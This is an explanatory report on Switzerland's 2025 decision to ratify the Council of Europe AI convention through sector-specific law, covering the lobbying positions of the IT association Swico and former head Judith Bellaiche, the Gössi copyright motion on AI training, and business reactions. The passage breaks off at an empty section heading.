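# Judith Bellaiche, Swico and Switzerland's 2025 decision on the Council of Europe AI convention

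## What did the Federal Council decide in February 2025?

Judith Bellaiche is a former member of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament. She is also a former head of Swico, the business association of Switzerland's IT and internet industry. Swico commented on the government's AI decision of 12 February 2025, but Bellaiche is not known to have done so herself.

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, chose to ratify the Council of Europe AI convention and to adapt Swiss law to it, sector by sector as far as possible. It did not propose a general AI law like the EU's AI Act.

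### The treaty and how far it reaches

The treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based organisation separate from the EU. Its 46 member states include Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and it is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI convention) is the first agreement on AI that binds the states that join it. The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) reports that 57 countries negotiated the text under a Swiss chair. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

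By signing a treaty, a government declares that it supports the text and intends to join, but only ratification binds the state. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the convention for Switzerland in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. The Federal Council had announced the date a day earlier in *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Ratification takes longer because Swiss law has to fit the treaty first. The justice ministry drafts a law, and cantons, parties and associations such as Swico comment on it in a formal consultation (*Vernehmlassung*). The Federal Council then revises the draft and sends it to parliament with an explanatory dispatch. If both chambers approve it, opponents have 100 days to collect the 50,000 signatures that force a popular vote. The Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the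 date for the consultation, so Switzerland has signed the AI convention but is not yet bound by it.

The convention aims to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to decommissioning. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. States must also offer people legal remedies, keep a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems, and have an effective body to supervise compliance. They have wide discretion in how they do this. For instance, the convention bans no use of AI and only obliges states to examine whether they need bans or moratoria. It does not cover national defence or most research, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security.

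The negotiators disagreed about private companies and reached a compromise. Where a public authority uses AI, or a company does so on its behalf, the state must apply the convention's provisions. For the rest of the private sector, it must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how it intends to do so. In principle, that could include voluntary measures, but the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) doubts in its legal analysis, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), that these alone would be enough in Switzerland. The state could, however, require companies to set up self-regulation, or support them in doing so.

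Fundamental rights in Switzerland mainly protect people against the state, and they usually affect dealings between private parties only through ordinary statutes. The Bundesamt für Justiz concluded that the convention would matter in the private sector only where fundamental rights have some effect on such dealings. It would probably not cover a dispute over a robot mower that cuts half the lawn, an example the office gave.

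### The options on the table

In November 2023, the Federal Council had asked for a survey of its options. The communications office and the foreign ministry then prepared an AI overview that described three approaches, each going further than the one before.

Under the most modest option, each federal agency would continue to amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, and Switzerland would not ratify the convention. This would probably cost least and leave business the most freedom. But the Federal Office of Communications expected agencies to solve the same problems in different ways, especially how to make AI decisions transparent and traceable. It judged that the government would find it difficult to meet its objectives this way.

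A middle option was to ratify the convention while continuing the sectoral work. The overview outlined a narrower and a wider version of this option, which differ considerably for companies.

| Matter | Narrower implementation | Wider implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems the state uses | Possibly private systems too |
| Risk and impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited circle of private actors | More private actors, in more detail, possibly with an authority's confirmation |
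| Discrimination by private actors | No extension of fundamental-rights guarantees | Possibly stronger protection |
| Supervision of the new rules | Existing authorities, with powers to investigate but not to penalise | Possibly powers to issue decisions and penalties |

The most ambitious approach was to ratify the convention and also copy the EU AI Act's product rules, which set duties according to the risk of each use. The appeal was easier access to the EU market, but this required the EU to agree to update its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland. Under that agreement, each side accepts the other's product checks, and the AI Act affects 12 of the 20 product sectors covered. Without an update, Swiss companies would take on the EU's duties without gaining easier access. The Federal Office of Communications thought an update possible in 2028 at the earliest.

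A Swiss copy of the Act would probably have added little cost for Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU, because they already have to follow it. The new costs would have fallen on companies that sell only in Switzerland, and the office could not estimate how many Swiss AI products this would affect. It cited the European Commission's estimate that compliance could cost up to 4 to 5 percent of the investment in a high-risk system, with conformity checks adding another 2 to 5 percent.

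### What the government chose

The Federal Council took the middle course. The official wording, in the Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence*, comes down to these points:

- Switzerland will incorporate the AI convention into its law.
- Where that requires new legislation, the changes should be as sector-specific as possible. General rules across sectors are for central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection.
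- Alongside the legislation, the government will develop measures that are not legally binding, such as self-declaration agreements or industry solutions.

The Federal Council said briefly that its approach should strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and raise public trust in AI. According to the overview, the other two approaches had drawbacks: sectoral work alone would have done too little for rights and trust, while copying the EU would have meant dense regulation for an uncertain gain in trade. In its press release of the same day, *AI regulation* (2025), the Federal Council added that work on sectors such as healthcare and transport would continue.

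The Federal Council did not specify in its published points whether implementation would be narrow or wide. Its preference for sectoral rules and voluntary measures suggests narrow implementation, but the draft law must cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, and the requirements in each area could be light or heavy.

In choosing a "sector-specific" approach, the government decided against a comprehensive AI act on the EU model, but not against every rule that applies across the economy. The overview had found that ratification appears to need some cross-sector measures, however modest the implementation, and it left open whether they belong in existing statutes or a new one.

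### The gaps in Swiss law

How much Swiss law has to change depends on what it already covers. The Bundesamt für Justiz compared the convention, article by article, with Swiss law as it stood at the end of August 2024. It started from the premise that existing law already applies to AI, because Swiss statutes mostly avoid naming particular technologies.

Existing Swiss law seems to be enough for some of the convention's articles, such as those on protecting democratic processes and on public consultation. It has relevant rules on transparency, safe innovation, legal remedies and procedural safeguards, but they do not go far enough. The largest gaps concern risk assessment and supervision. The Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment for some uses of personal data, but no general framework covers AI systems. Switzerland also has independent supervisors, such as the data protection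 commissioner, but none is responsible for everything the convention covers.

Discrimination is harder to classify. Swiss law bans it between private parties only in certain fields or on certain grounds, and legal scholars were calling this protection patchy well before AI entered the debate. In 2016 the Federal Council declined to add a general ban to private law. The Bundesamt für Justiz expected AI to worsen and speed up these known problems, but it saw no reason in principle to treat discrimination by software differently from any other kind. It considered a general strengthening of the ban a matter of political will. However, it thought legislation on transparency and impact assessment was necessary because bias in AI systems is hard to detect and prove.

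The analysis was presented as a first pass and did not cover cantonal law. This omission matters because the cantons run most of the school system and would have to implement the convention in their own areas of responsibility.

### Why companies have no new duties yet

The Federal Supreme Court allows people to rely on a treaty provision directly in a Swiss court only if the provision is unconditional and clear enough to decide a concrete case. Most of the AI convention is not written that way. Its first article requires each state to adopt or maintain suitable measures but leaves the choice of measures to the state. The day after the decision, the law firm Bär & Karrer concluded in *No Swiss AI Act* (2025) that the convention does not directly bind private parties or give them legal claims.

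Under Swiss constitutional law, too, important provisions on people's rights and duties belong in a federal statute. Companies will therefore get new duties from the convention only once Swiss lawmakers write them into Swiss law. Until then, they have to follow existing law, including the Data Protection Act and the Gender Equality Act.

The Bundesamt für Justiz did not consider the point fully settled, because a court might read a particular provision differently after ratification. Someone could also sue the state for failing to act, but if the provision does not specify how the state must act, the court would probably only call on parliament to legislate. Both cases would concern a failure by the state.

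### An employer that screens applicants

Suppose a private company in Zurich uses AI software to rank job applications, and a manager then interviews the top ten applicants. The Bundesamt für Justiz cites a survey of large Swiss companies, run in 2018 and repeated in 2020, in which about two thirds used software of this general kind to manage staff and 39 percent named recruitment as a purpose. It is unclear how many of these tools count as AI.

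The risk is also familiar. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had developed a recruiting program that systematically marked down women's CVs because it had learned from ten years of hiring mostly men. Leaving out the applicant's sex did not help, since the program could infer it from other details.

Under the EU AI Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk. Its maker must manage risks, meet data quality standards, document the system in detail and put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. An employer that uses the software has lighter duties, such as informing staff representatives and the workers concerned. An employer that substantially modifies the software also takes on the maker's duties.

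These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to recruitment software, and the later one to AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

The Act does not normally apply to the Zurich company when it hires for Zurich, but it probably does when the company ranks candidates for an office in Munich, because the Act also covers Swiss users of AI systems whose results are used in the EU.

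The AI convention imposes no obligations on the company itself. Once Switzerland ratifies it, the state must address the risk that such software discriminates, and provide for transparency, remedies and supervision. The link to private hiring is firm for sex discrimination, because the Gender Equality Act already covers recruitment by private employers. It looks weaker for age or origin, where a rejected applicant has to rely largely on general provisions that protect dignity and personality.

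Swiss law has to settle the rest. Under the Data Protection Act, a company must generally tell people when software alone has made a decision that significantly affects them, and they can ask for a human to review it. That duty does not apply in the example because the manager chooses whom to interview, even though the ranking determined which applications the manager seriously considered. The Bundesamt für Justiz suggested extending the duty to partly automated decisions, and the overview listed the same change as a possible measure even under narrow implementation.

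It is less certain whether the company would also have to assess its software for bias. A narrow law might exempt it, since only a limited group of private actors would have to do assessments. A wider law could require one and let a supervisor penalise the company for skipping it.

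## What was Bellaiche's part, and what did Swico want before the decision?

For four years Judith Bellaiche led Swico and sat in the national parliament at the same time. A lawyer by training, she had worked in finance, co-founded a company and joined Zurich's cantonal parliament in 2011 before becoming head of Swico in 2019. That June, the business magazine Organisator reported that she was also running for the National Council, from a promising fifth place on the Zurich list of the centrist Green Liberals. She won a seat that autumn. *Judith Bellaiche*, her candidate profile on the voting advice site Smartvote, still listed both jobs as her occupation before the 2023 election, but she did not return to parliament afterwards.

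Members of the Swiss parliament commonly keep another job, so the combination was not unusual. But it makes her public role in those years harder to interpret, because she could have been acting as a politician, for the industry, or both.

### Her record on AI

Few of Bellaiche's own statements on AI regulation are on record. According to RegHorizon's *Judith Bellaiche*, a speaker profile from her time in parliament, she urged the government to take part in European discussions on regulation because she saw a gap opening between Switzerland and other economies. This is someone else's undated summary, and it mentions neither AI nor any particular law. Taking part in the discussions is also a much weaker demand than adopting the EU's rules. The Social Democrats did want the latter: the legal news site datenrecht.ch lists a 2023 motion from their parliamentary group to adopt the EU's AI regulation.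 (A motion instructs the Federal Council to act, but only if both chambers accept it.)

Her clearest connection with AI is through digital ethics. *Judith Bellaiche*, the business newspaper Handelszeitung's page of articles about her, includes one on guidelines she offered start-ups for checking the ethics of their products and algorithms. In January 2024, while she still headed Swico, its Digital Ethics Circle published a leaflet on generative AI, as the business news site Moneycab reported. These voluntary tools fit the self-regulation that Swico later recommended, but we can't tell from them whether Bellaiche preferred it to legislation.

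She had left both posts by the time the Federal Council decided in February 2025, so she could no longer speak on the matter in parliament.

### The change of leadership

Moneycab reported on 28 February 2024 that Bellaiche had decided to leave Swico after about five years and that its board was setting up a search committee. On 17 May it reported that Swico had chosen Jon Fanzun to take over on 1 August. Fanzun had been secretary general of the FDP, Switzerland's main free-market liberal party, according to The Swiss Times' *Jonas Projer has been elected as the new FDP Secretary General* (2024). The commercial register now lists Fanzun as Swico's general manager, according to Swiss Graph's *Jon Fanzun*.

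Swico published its main position paper on AI between those dates, in July 2024. Its president, Adrian Müller, signed the foreword with Simon Ruesch, head of legal and public affairs, who had joined only that February. Neither Bellaiche nor Fanzun signed it. Some of the work may have begun under Bellaiche, but the paper is evidence of Swico's position, not of hers.

The timing was useful for a lobby group because the government was gathering outside views during 2024. The full text of the AI overview, *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM in German), describes this process. Interested groups could present their positions at meetings of the Plateforme Tripartite, a forum open to everyone, and in September Federal Councillor Rösti discussed possible approaches with experts from business, academia and civil society.

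### The economic promise

Swico's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2024) opens with the size of the association and its industry. Swico had more than 750 members, including developers, providers, hosts and users of AI, and the industry employed about 200,000 people. Swico wanted Switzerland to become a "global AI hub" and compared AI's potential with the invention of the wheel, or at least with the industrial revolution.

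Swico took its economic figures from consultancies. PwC expected generative AI to add 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points to Swiss growth each year, when the government was forecasting total growth of 1.2 percent for 2024 and 1.7 percent for 2025. That would make the economy 25 to 50 billion francs larger by 2030 than the 860 billion otherwise expected. Accenture estimated 93 billion francs of additional value by 2030. The two firms may have measured different things, but Swico cited both without reconciling them. It attributed the expected gains to Switzerland's large pharmaceutical and financial sectors and to AI's effect on office work. One example was a major fraud trial in which the defence lawyers searched 30,000 binders of files with AI, while the prosecutors spent months doing the same work by hand.

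These forecasts are of little use for judging regulation. PwC assumes that companies and the government take deliberate steps to adopt the technology, and none of the figures compares Switzerland with and without an AI act. In a chart that Swico reprinted, PwC even calls for "clear, internationally aligned regulation" to attract companies that benefit from generative AI. The economic case therefore supports making AI easy to adopt, but it doesn't show which laws would do that.

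### Does existing law already cover the risks?

In the paper, Swico observed that people everywhere have much the same worries: opaque decisions, discrimination, manipulation, unclear liability and loss of privacy. Its main legal argument was that Swiss law already "largely" dealt with all of these, and it cited the Data Protection Act, the constitutional and criminal bans on discrimination, the protection of personality, the law on unfair competition and employment law. It said that changes to existing statutes would mostly be enough to close any gaps.

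Its example was surveillance. The Chinese state uses facial recognition to monitor people in public, while Swiss authorities may carry out comprehensive surveillance only under strict conditions, because the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights protect privacy. This is a fair point about the state, but it is much less reassuring about private employers and insurers, because fundamental rights seldom bind them directly.

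The government had once thought much as Swico did. According to BAKOM, a federal working group concluded in 2019 that the general legal framework was basically sufficient for AI, though the group saw a considerable need for action in some areas. By November 2023 the Federal Council wanted the question reopened. Swico still relied on a 2021 position paper by the legal scholar Florent Thouvenin and colleagues to support its view that algorithms rarely create entirely new problems. That paper predates both the AI convention and ChatGPT, whose release Swico itself called AI's "iPhone moment".

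A month after Swico's paper, the Bundesamt für Justiz completed the federal legal analysis, which supports the part of Swico's claim that concerns liability. The office found that AI raises questions about copyright, civil liability and criminal responsibility that current rules can in principle answer.

Swico's position was weaker on transparency, risk assessment and supervision, where the Bundesamt für Justiz found gaps. The office considered legal changes necessary both to ratify the convention and to meet the challenges of AI more generally, so the gaps were not merely a product of the treaty.

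The disagreement is partly about what it means for the law to "cover" a risk. Most of the laws on Swico's list prohibit something or let people make a claim after they have been harmed. The gaps mainly concern earlier steps: who has to examine a system before using it, what people learn about it, and who checks. For example, a ban on discrimination does little against bias that nobody detects.

Swico's other claim, that amending existing laws would mostly be enough, held up better. Neither the federal analysis nor the AI overview refuted it. BAKOM reviewed the rules planned in individual sectors and found that the same problems recur across them, especially discrimination, data protection and poor transparency, though their importance varies by sector. The recurrence is a reason for a common rule, but the variation also gives Swico's side a reason to let each sector set its own.

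### Against Brussels, for London and Washington

In Swico's view, Switzerland could either follow the EU and put risks first, or follow Britain and the United States and put opportunities first. Swico considered the second option clearly more promising.

Swico argued that the EU AI Act's new compliance duties and authorities would bring bureaucracy and uncertainty, and so hold back innovation. Its evidence was mostly political. It noted criticism from the French, German and Italian governments and quoted President Emmanuel Macron's warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Macron was hardly a neutral source, since France was promoting its own AI companies at the time. Swico gave no estimate of what the Act would cost Swiss businesses. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

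The American model consisted of President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 and voluntary commitments by companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Swico described the order as setting priorities without specific rules, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about three weeks before the Federal Council's decision.

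Britain's approach was closer to what Swico wanted for Switzerland. The British government had decided against a dedicated AI law. Existing regulators were to apply five principles in their own fields (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) and issue new guidance where necessary. Swico wanted Switzerland to apply existing laws first and adjust them only where necessary, on the basis of principles. But it wanted self-regulators in particular to make the adjustments within each sector, which gives the industry a larger role than in the British approach as Swico described it.

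Swico in effect rejected the EU's AI Act as a model for Swiss law, but it still wanted Switzerland to take EU rules into account. Because international suppliers develop many of the AI systems that Swiss companies use, it asked Switzerland to admit systems that already meet the stricter EU requirements. It also insisted that Switzerland avoid a "Swiss finish", the critics' term for Swiss rules that go beyond the EU's or differ from them.

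### The convention and self-regulation

Swico treated the AI convention mainly as a diplomatic success. It stressed that Switzerland had chaired the negotiations, which included countries outside Europe such as the United States and Japan. It saw a chance for Geneva, as a seat of international organisations, to shape rules that favour innovation. It said little about the treaty's content. It wrote that the treaty regulates AI in the public and private sectors, but did not mention how much more freedom states have in dealing with companies.

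Swico did not say whether Switzerland should ratify the convention. It accepted that a Swiss solution could not be completely detached from recognised standards, because Swiss companies need to trade with the EU, the United States and India, and it named the convention as one example of such a standard. That position is equally compatible with ratifying the treaty and with staying out while borrowing some of its principles.

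The paper is much firmer on self-regulation. Swico argued that companies are close to the market and can respond to a fast-moving technology sooner than parliament. It therefore wanted lawmakers to step in only where self-regulation "indisputably" fails to solve a new problem adequately. Taken literally, this would let an industry prevent a law by disputing that self-regulation had failed.

To show that the industry takes responsibility, Swico cited its members' code of conduct, the Digital Ethics Circle it had set up in 2020, and the circle's leaflet on seven pitfalls of ChatGPT and similar tools. It also cited the principles of companies such as IBM, Meta and Google, and Anthropic's research into how AI models work internally. These examples are very uneven. The code dates from January 2015, and Swico said it covered matters from integrity to social and environmental sustainability but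 mentioned no rule on AI. The leaflet can help careful users but isn't binding. Swico did not describe what happens to a company that breaks its own principles or how an affected person could complain, which is a serious omission given the gap in supervision.

### What Swico demanded

Swico ended its paper with four demands, only one of which was about legislation. The other three were for easy public access to knowledge about AI, closer cooperation between universities and industry with more investment in research, and an active role for Switzerland in shaping the AI economy. Elsewhere in the paper, Swico listed some of the practical needs, such as cloud capacity, a broad 5G network, access to data and a more resilient electricity supply.

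On legal matters, Swico demanded that Switzerland do without a "pure AI technology law" and instead follow selected national and international principles and good practice. It also wanted Switzerland to create room for innovation, for example through sandboxes, where companies can test new technology under supervision. Swico expected this approach to bring legal certainty and access to foreign markets.

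The wording clearly rules out a Swiss copy of the EU AI Act, but it may not rule out a short statute that applies the convention's requirements on transparency and risk assessment across sectors. Such a law might count as a "pure AI technology law" because it would deal only with AI, but it could be far lighter than the EU's. In July 2024 Swico did not say whether it would oppose one.

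## How did Swico respond, and what did it ask for?

Swico approved of at least part of the Federal Council's decision. It titled its response "Bundesrat legt KI-Kurs fest. Ein Schritt in die richtige Richtung" (the Federal Council sets its AI course, a step in the right direction). Swico explained its reasons in *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2025* (2025), its review of the spring session of parliament.

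Swico expressly welcomed the plan to adapt existing law sector by sector where necessary, which it called pragmatic, and the government's emphasis on self-regulation and industry solutions, which it called liberal. Both matched its own demands of July 2024. Its comments on the decision don't mention the AI convention or the general rules that the government had reserved for areas relevant to fundamental rights, so we can't infer from them whether Swico wanted Switzerland to ratify the treaty.

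Swico's session papers still mention older proposals by Bellaiche, including a failed initiative on the scope of the Postal Act and a motion against mass surveillance of private chats, but neither concerns AI regulation.

### Conditions for adopting foreign rules

The same review contains Swico's comments on the government's annual report on foreign economic policy. Swico welcomed the government's work on common international standards, but it wanted Switzerland to adopt foreign standards and regulations only where they add real value, and to do so proportionately. It named AI as one such field, along with the EU's rules on digital services and cybersecurity.

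Swico also insisted that Switzerland should not legislate ahead of other important jurisdictions, such as the EU, and should avoid a Swiss finish.

These conditions leave a lot of room for judgement. The AI convention is an international standard of the kind Swico favours, but its added value depends on how Switzerland implements it, and Swico did not explain how to measure that value. A dispute over copyright soon tested the conditions in practice.

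### The Gössi motion

Petra Gössi is a member of the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament. In December 2024 she submitted motion 24.4596, which called for comprehensive protection of journalism and other copyrighted works when AI providers use them. WBK-S's *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025), a report by the chamber's education and culture committee, reproduces the original text. It asked for three clarifications in the Copyright Act:

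- Generative AI services need the rights holder's consent to extract, process and offer such works again.
- They cannot rely on copyright exceptions, such as those for private use or scientific research.
- Swiss law applies, and Swiss courts have jurisdiction, when a service offers the content in Switzerland.

Gössi was most concerned about the media. She argued that international AI companies were training models on media content without permission. She also objected to services such as Perplexity, which look up articles, reword them and present them as answers. She said that AI even gets round the paywalls of Swiss media, and that these media then lose out to services built on their reporting.

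On 19 February 2025, a week after announcing its approach to AI, the Federal Council recommended that parliament accept the motion. This surprised Swico, because the government had planned to examine media and copyright as part of its AI work until the end of 2026. The federal legal analysis had also left open whether AI training affects copyright.

Swico's point about the timing was reasonable. But its objection to a special rule for AI in copyright law is hard to reconcile with its praise for the sector-specific approach, because amending the Copyright Act is the sort of change that approach involves.

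The Council of States accepted the motion unopposed on 20 March, but even its supporters were cautious about the details. Gössi suggested a round table to find a fair balance of interests, and her colleague Isabelle Chassot warned that a special Swiss rule could quickly cause problems.

### Opt-in or opt-out?

Swico understood the motion as an opt-in rule that would require AI developers to get permission before training on a work. The EU has an opt-out rule instead. Article 4 of its copyright directive permits text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of content) unless the rights holder has expressly objected.

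An opt-in would require AI developers to get permission before using a work, such as a newspaper's archive, while an opt-out would let them use it until the owner objects. Since a large model learns from a huge number of works, asking each owner could be very expensive. Swico considered the opt-in hardly workable and expected it to make developing AI models in Switzerland much harder.

*Copyright in the Age of AI*, a bulletin by the Swiss law firm Homburger, also described the proposal as exceptionally restrictive by international standards. Swico's charge of a Swiss finish therefore seems fair, at least compared with the EU.

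Swico was less convincing when it argued that publishers can already protect themselves. It pointed out that they can put articles behind a paywall, and that bypassing one is a criminal offence. They can also use robots.txt files or meta tags to tell particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away, so a publisher can refuse one company's AI training and still appear in another company's search results. Swico concluded that publishers who leave their content open to AI crawlers have chosen to do so.

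Gössi's claim that AI gets round paywalls is a direct reply to this. If she is right, publishers have a legal remedy but may struggle to enforce it, especially against companies abroad. Robots.txt files have a similar weakness, because they work only if the crawler's operator respects them, and they don't help with articles that developers have already used.

Some supporters mainly wanted to be paid. According to Schweizer Musikzeitung's *Suisseculture sees a need for action on AI*, Suisseculture, the umbrella organisation of Swiss cultural associations, backed the motion because it expected licences and remuneration to create a well-ordered market. It thought licensing models could also take account of the concerns of science and business. This partly answers Swico's objection, since developers would not have to negotiate with every author if they could get licences from a central body.

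### How parliament changed the motion

The National Council's education and culture committee (WBK-N) heard representatives of business, research, the media and culture before taking a position. In *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025), it noted that copyright protects the form of a work and not the information in it, whereas AI systems mainly use the information. This is also a problem for the original motion, because a stricter Copyright Act might not help a publisher much if a service takes only the facts from a news story and puts them in its own words.

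The committee thought the most promising solution was a collective one that includes rights holders automatically but lets them opt out. It had reservations, particularly about the role of collecting societies, which license works and collect fees on behalf of many authors. Swico also wanted an opt-out, but the financial terms of the two models could differ considerably.

| Model | If the rights holder does nothing | Who has to act |
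|---|---|---|
| Original Gössi motion | The AI provider may not use the work | The provider must ask for consent |
| EU rule on text and data mining | The provider may use the work | The rights holder must object |
| Collective solution with opt-out | The collective arrangement covers the work, probably for a fee | The rights holder must withdraw |

The committee voted 18 to 6, with one abstention, to propose deleting Gössi's three specific points. It kept the general instruction to protect copyrighted works and added that Switzerland must not lose ground internationally in AI research, development and commercialisation. A minority wanted to reject the motion altogether.

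The National Council adopted the new text on 16 September 2025 by 121 votes to 66. Katja Christ, who spoke for the committee, said the original would have amounted to a ban. Swico's *Sessionsrückblick Herbstsession 2025* (2025) calls the vote a clear commitment to Switzerland as a place for AI. Swico still opposed the motion but preferred the amended text if parliament was determined to act. In that case it considered an opt-out essential, along with copyright exceptions that do not obstruct innovation or its commercial use.

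Swico also took the 66 votes against as confirmation that there was no urgent need for legislation. This is a strange reading, since Swico lost the vote on that point. According to WBK-S, the National Council saw a need for action and warned of a market failure in which it no longer pays to produce human-made content.

### The September 2025 paper

Ten days after the vote, Swico set out its position in *KI & Urheberrecht* (2025). It accepted that copyright still applies in the age of AI and welcomed a thorough debate. But it called for a gradual "evolution" of the law in step with other countries, warning that a separate Swiss solution would make it practically impossible to train large language models in Switzerland.

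In the spring review, Swico cited the government's view that someone first needed to examine whether AI training is relevant to copyright. In the September paper, it went further and asserted that training does not copy works in the sense of Swiss copyright law, because a model learns patterns and relationships from legally available content.

This claim weakens Swico's own case for the opt-out. In the EU, an objection has legal force because it removes the exception that would otherwise allow the use. If training in Switzerland does not involve copyright, an author who objects may have no copyright claim against a developer who ignores the objection. Switzerland would probably have to write the opt-out into law to protect authors, but Swico saw no urgent need to legislate.

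Swico again made an economic argument. It expected AI to bring productivity gains of 28 to 85 billion francs over ten years, equivalent to growth of 3.6 to 11 percent, or very roughly 0.4 to 1 percent a year. It cited a report by Implement Consulting, as well as *Die Schweiz als KI-Vorreiterin*, a study Swico itself had produced with PwC and economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation of Swiss business. The study's subtitle refers to new approaches to regulation, but Swico used the study here only for its economic forecast. As with the forecasts in its 2024 paper, the range does not show how much of the gain a stricter law would prevent.

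### From the motion to a draft law

In October 2025 the WBK-S unanimously recommended the amended text. It noted that the Federal Council could draw on foreign solutions and so avoid a Swiss finish. The motion then became binding, and by June 2026 federal officials were working on implementing it.

Swico has since taken up a second dispute in parliament. In June 2025 the Federal Council proposed that online services pay media companies for showing snippets, meaning the headlines and short extracts in search results. In *Sessionsempfehlungen Frühjahrssession 2026* (2026), its recommendations for the spring session, Swico called this a "link tax" and argued that snippets guide readers to articles. The government's impact assessment valued this benefit to the media at 77 to 106 million francs a year and found no real market failure. Swico also complained that the bill, unlike the EU's rules,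 covered even very short extracts.

Swico wanted parliament to send the bill back and link it to the Gössi motion. Both chambers did so, with the Council of States acting in June 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026) reported that the review was meant to address the effects of AI. In *Sessionsrückblick Sommersession 2026* (2026), Swico repeated that the Federal Council must consider the interests of business and innovation as well as intellectual property.

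Swico may not like the result. On 26 October 2026, Lena Leuenberger of the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property described the current work at a conference in Bern. In the headline of his report, the lawyer Martin Steiger summed up the plans as remuneration, a duty to obtain licences and a reversal of the burden of proof. Steiger (2026) also noted in *KI und Urheberrecht* that an open question is how rights holders can find out whether anyone has used their works. A reversed burden of proof would presumably make the AI provider show that it had not used a work. The amended motion allows for a licence duty that requires either permission from each owner or a collective licence. Requiring each owner's permission could come close to Gössi's original opt-in, while a collective licence would make the duty easier to meet.

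The EU's position is also less settled than it was. In the EU's current consultation on copyright, the German government has proposed that AI providers pay when their systems generate content in the EU. Providers would owe the money even if no particular work is recognisable in the result (Cornelißen 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). If the EU adopted the proposal, aligning with EU rules would no longer give Swico the light regulation it hoped for.

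### Did Swico's demands change?

Swico kept to its main principles of applying existing law first and avoiding special Swiss rules. It relied on the first principle well beyond copyright. For example, it repeatedly opposed Fabio Regazzi's motion for a national strategy against the misuse of images, including fakes made with AI. Swico argued that data protection law, criminal law and the existing cyber strategy were enough, and pointed to an industry project for telling real photos from AI-generated ones.

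In March 2026 Swico also opposed a request for a government study of how AI affects jobs and tax revenue. The National Council's economic committee had backed the request only by its chair's casting vote. Swico feared that the study would lead to a tax on AI. Citing the joint study, it acknowledged that AI would replace some work but expected new products and services to more than make up for this. Much of the evidence came from comparisons with earlier technologies, so the forecast is uncertain and does not seem to be a reason against a government study.

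Swico did support some state action. It favoured making federal data easier to reuse and examining how to provide better training data, as long as the state did not become the dominant supplier or pay permanent subsidies.

Swico's attitude to EU rules depended on whether they tightened or loosened regulation. It had warned against adopting the AI Act, but it used the EU's copyright opt-out as a model. In March 2026 it was dissatisfied with the Federal Council's answer on the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package to simplify its digital rules, because the government had hardly said where Switzerland might simplify its own. These positions are consistent with adopting foreign rules only where they add value, if value mainly means a lighter burden on business.

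Swico's tone has become more open to regulation. In a September 2026 interview with Bühlmann, in *Digitalpolitik ist Standortpolitik*, its chief executive, Jon Fanzun, said that the main question was no longer whether to regulate AI. He asked which risks additional rules would address and how they would fit with existing law, and said that "we" must identify gaps and close them. In July 2024 Swico had wanted lawmakers to act only where self-regulation "indisputably" fails. Fanzun's criteria are easier to meet: a rule should solve a concrete problem, reflect the level of risk, work in practice and not single out a technology. Swico's position on new rules therefore depends largely on whether it accepts the gaps that the Bundesamt für Justiz found.

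## How has the debate on implementation gone since?

The Federal Council has not yet published a draft law. It has postponed the consultation from the end of 2026 to spring 2027, and has so far made more progress on voluntary measures than on legislation. Business associations have mostly supported this approach, while critics in parliament want firmer rules. A second debate, about the most powerful AI models, began in 2026 because Switzerland will host an international AI summit in June 2027.

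### Support from business

Swico approved of the February 2025 decision, and the umbrella organisation economiesuisse welcomed it the same day. According to its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), many Swiss laws are already "KI-ready" (AI-ready), so lawmakers should only fix specific gaps. The organisation opposed restricting AI in advance and preferred to respond sector by sector once concrete problems appear.

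economiesuisse also wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's, to avoid new trade barriers, but it rejected the EU AI Act as a model. Both wishes can be met if "compatible" only means that a company can follow both sets of rules at once. If it means easier access to the EU market, they conflict, because Switzerland would first need rules equivalent to the EU's.

The banks gave similar reasons two days later. In *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland* (2025), the Swiss Bankers Association described existing law as largely sufficient. It wanted new provisions only for risks that AI creates or significantly increases, and only after an assessment of the regulation's costs and benefits. It saw putting existing law into practice as the main difficulty for banks, which use AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and money laundering.

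The association said that financial regulation already contains effective, risk-based rules that apply to AI, and suggested examining whether these could apply to all sectors, for the sake of fair competition. This suggestion doesn't fit the sector-specific approach very well. It is understandable, since banks already bear the cost of such rules and some of their competitors do not, but it would mean more regulation for many other companies, including some of Swico's members.

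Like Swico, the two associations did not mention the AI convention in their responses. They approved of the government's restraint but may not support the draft law.

### The Marti interpellation

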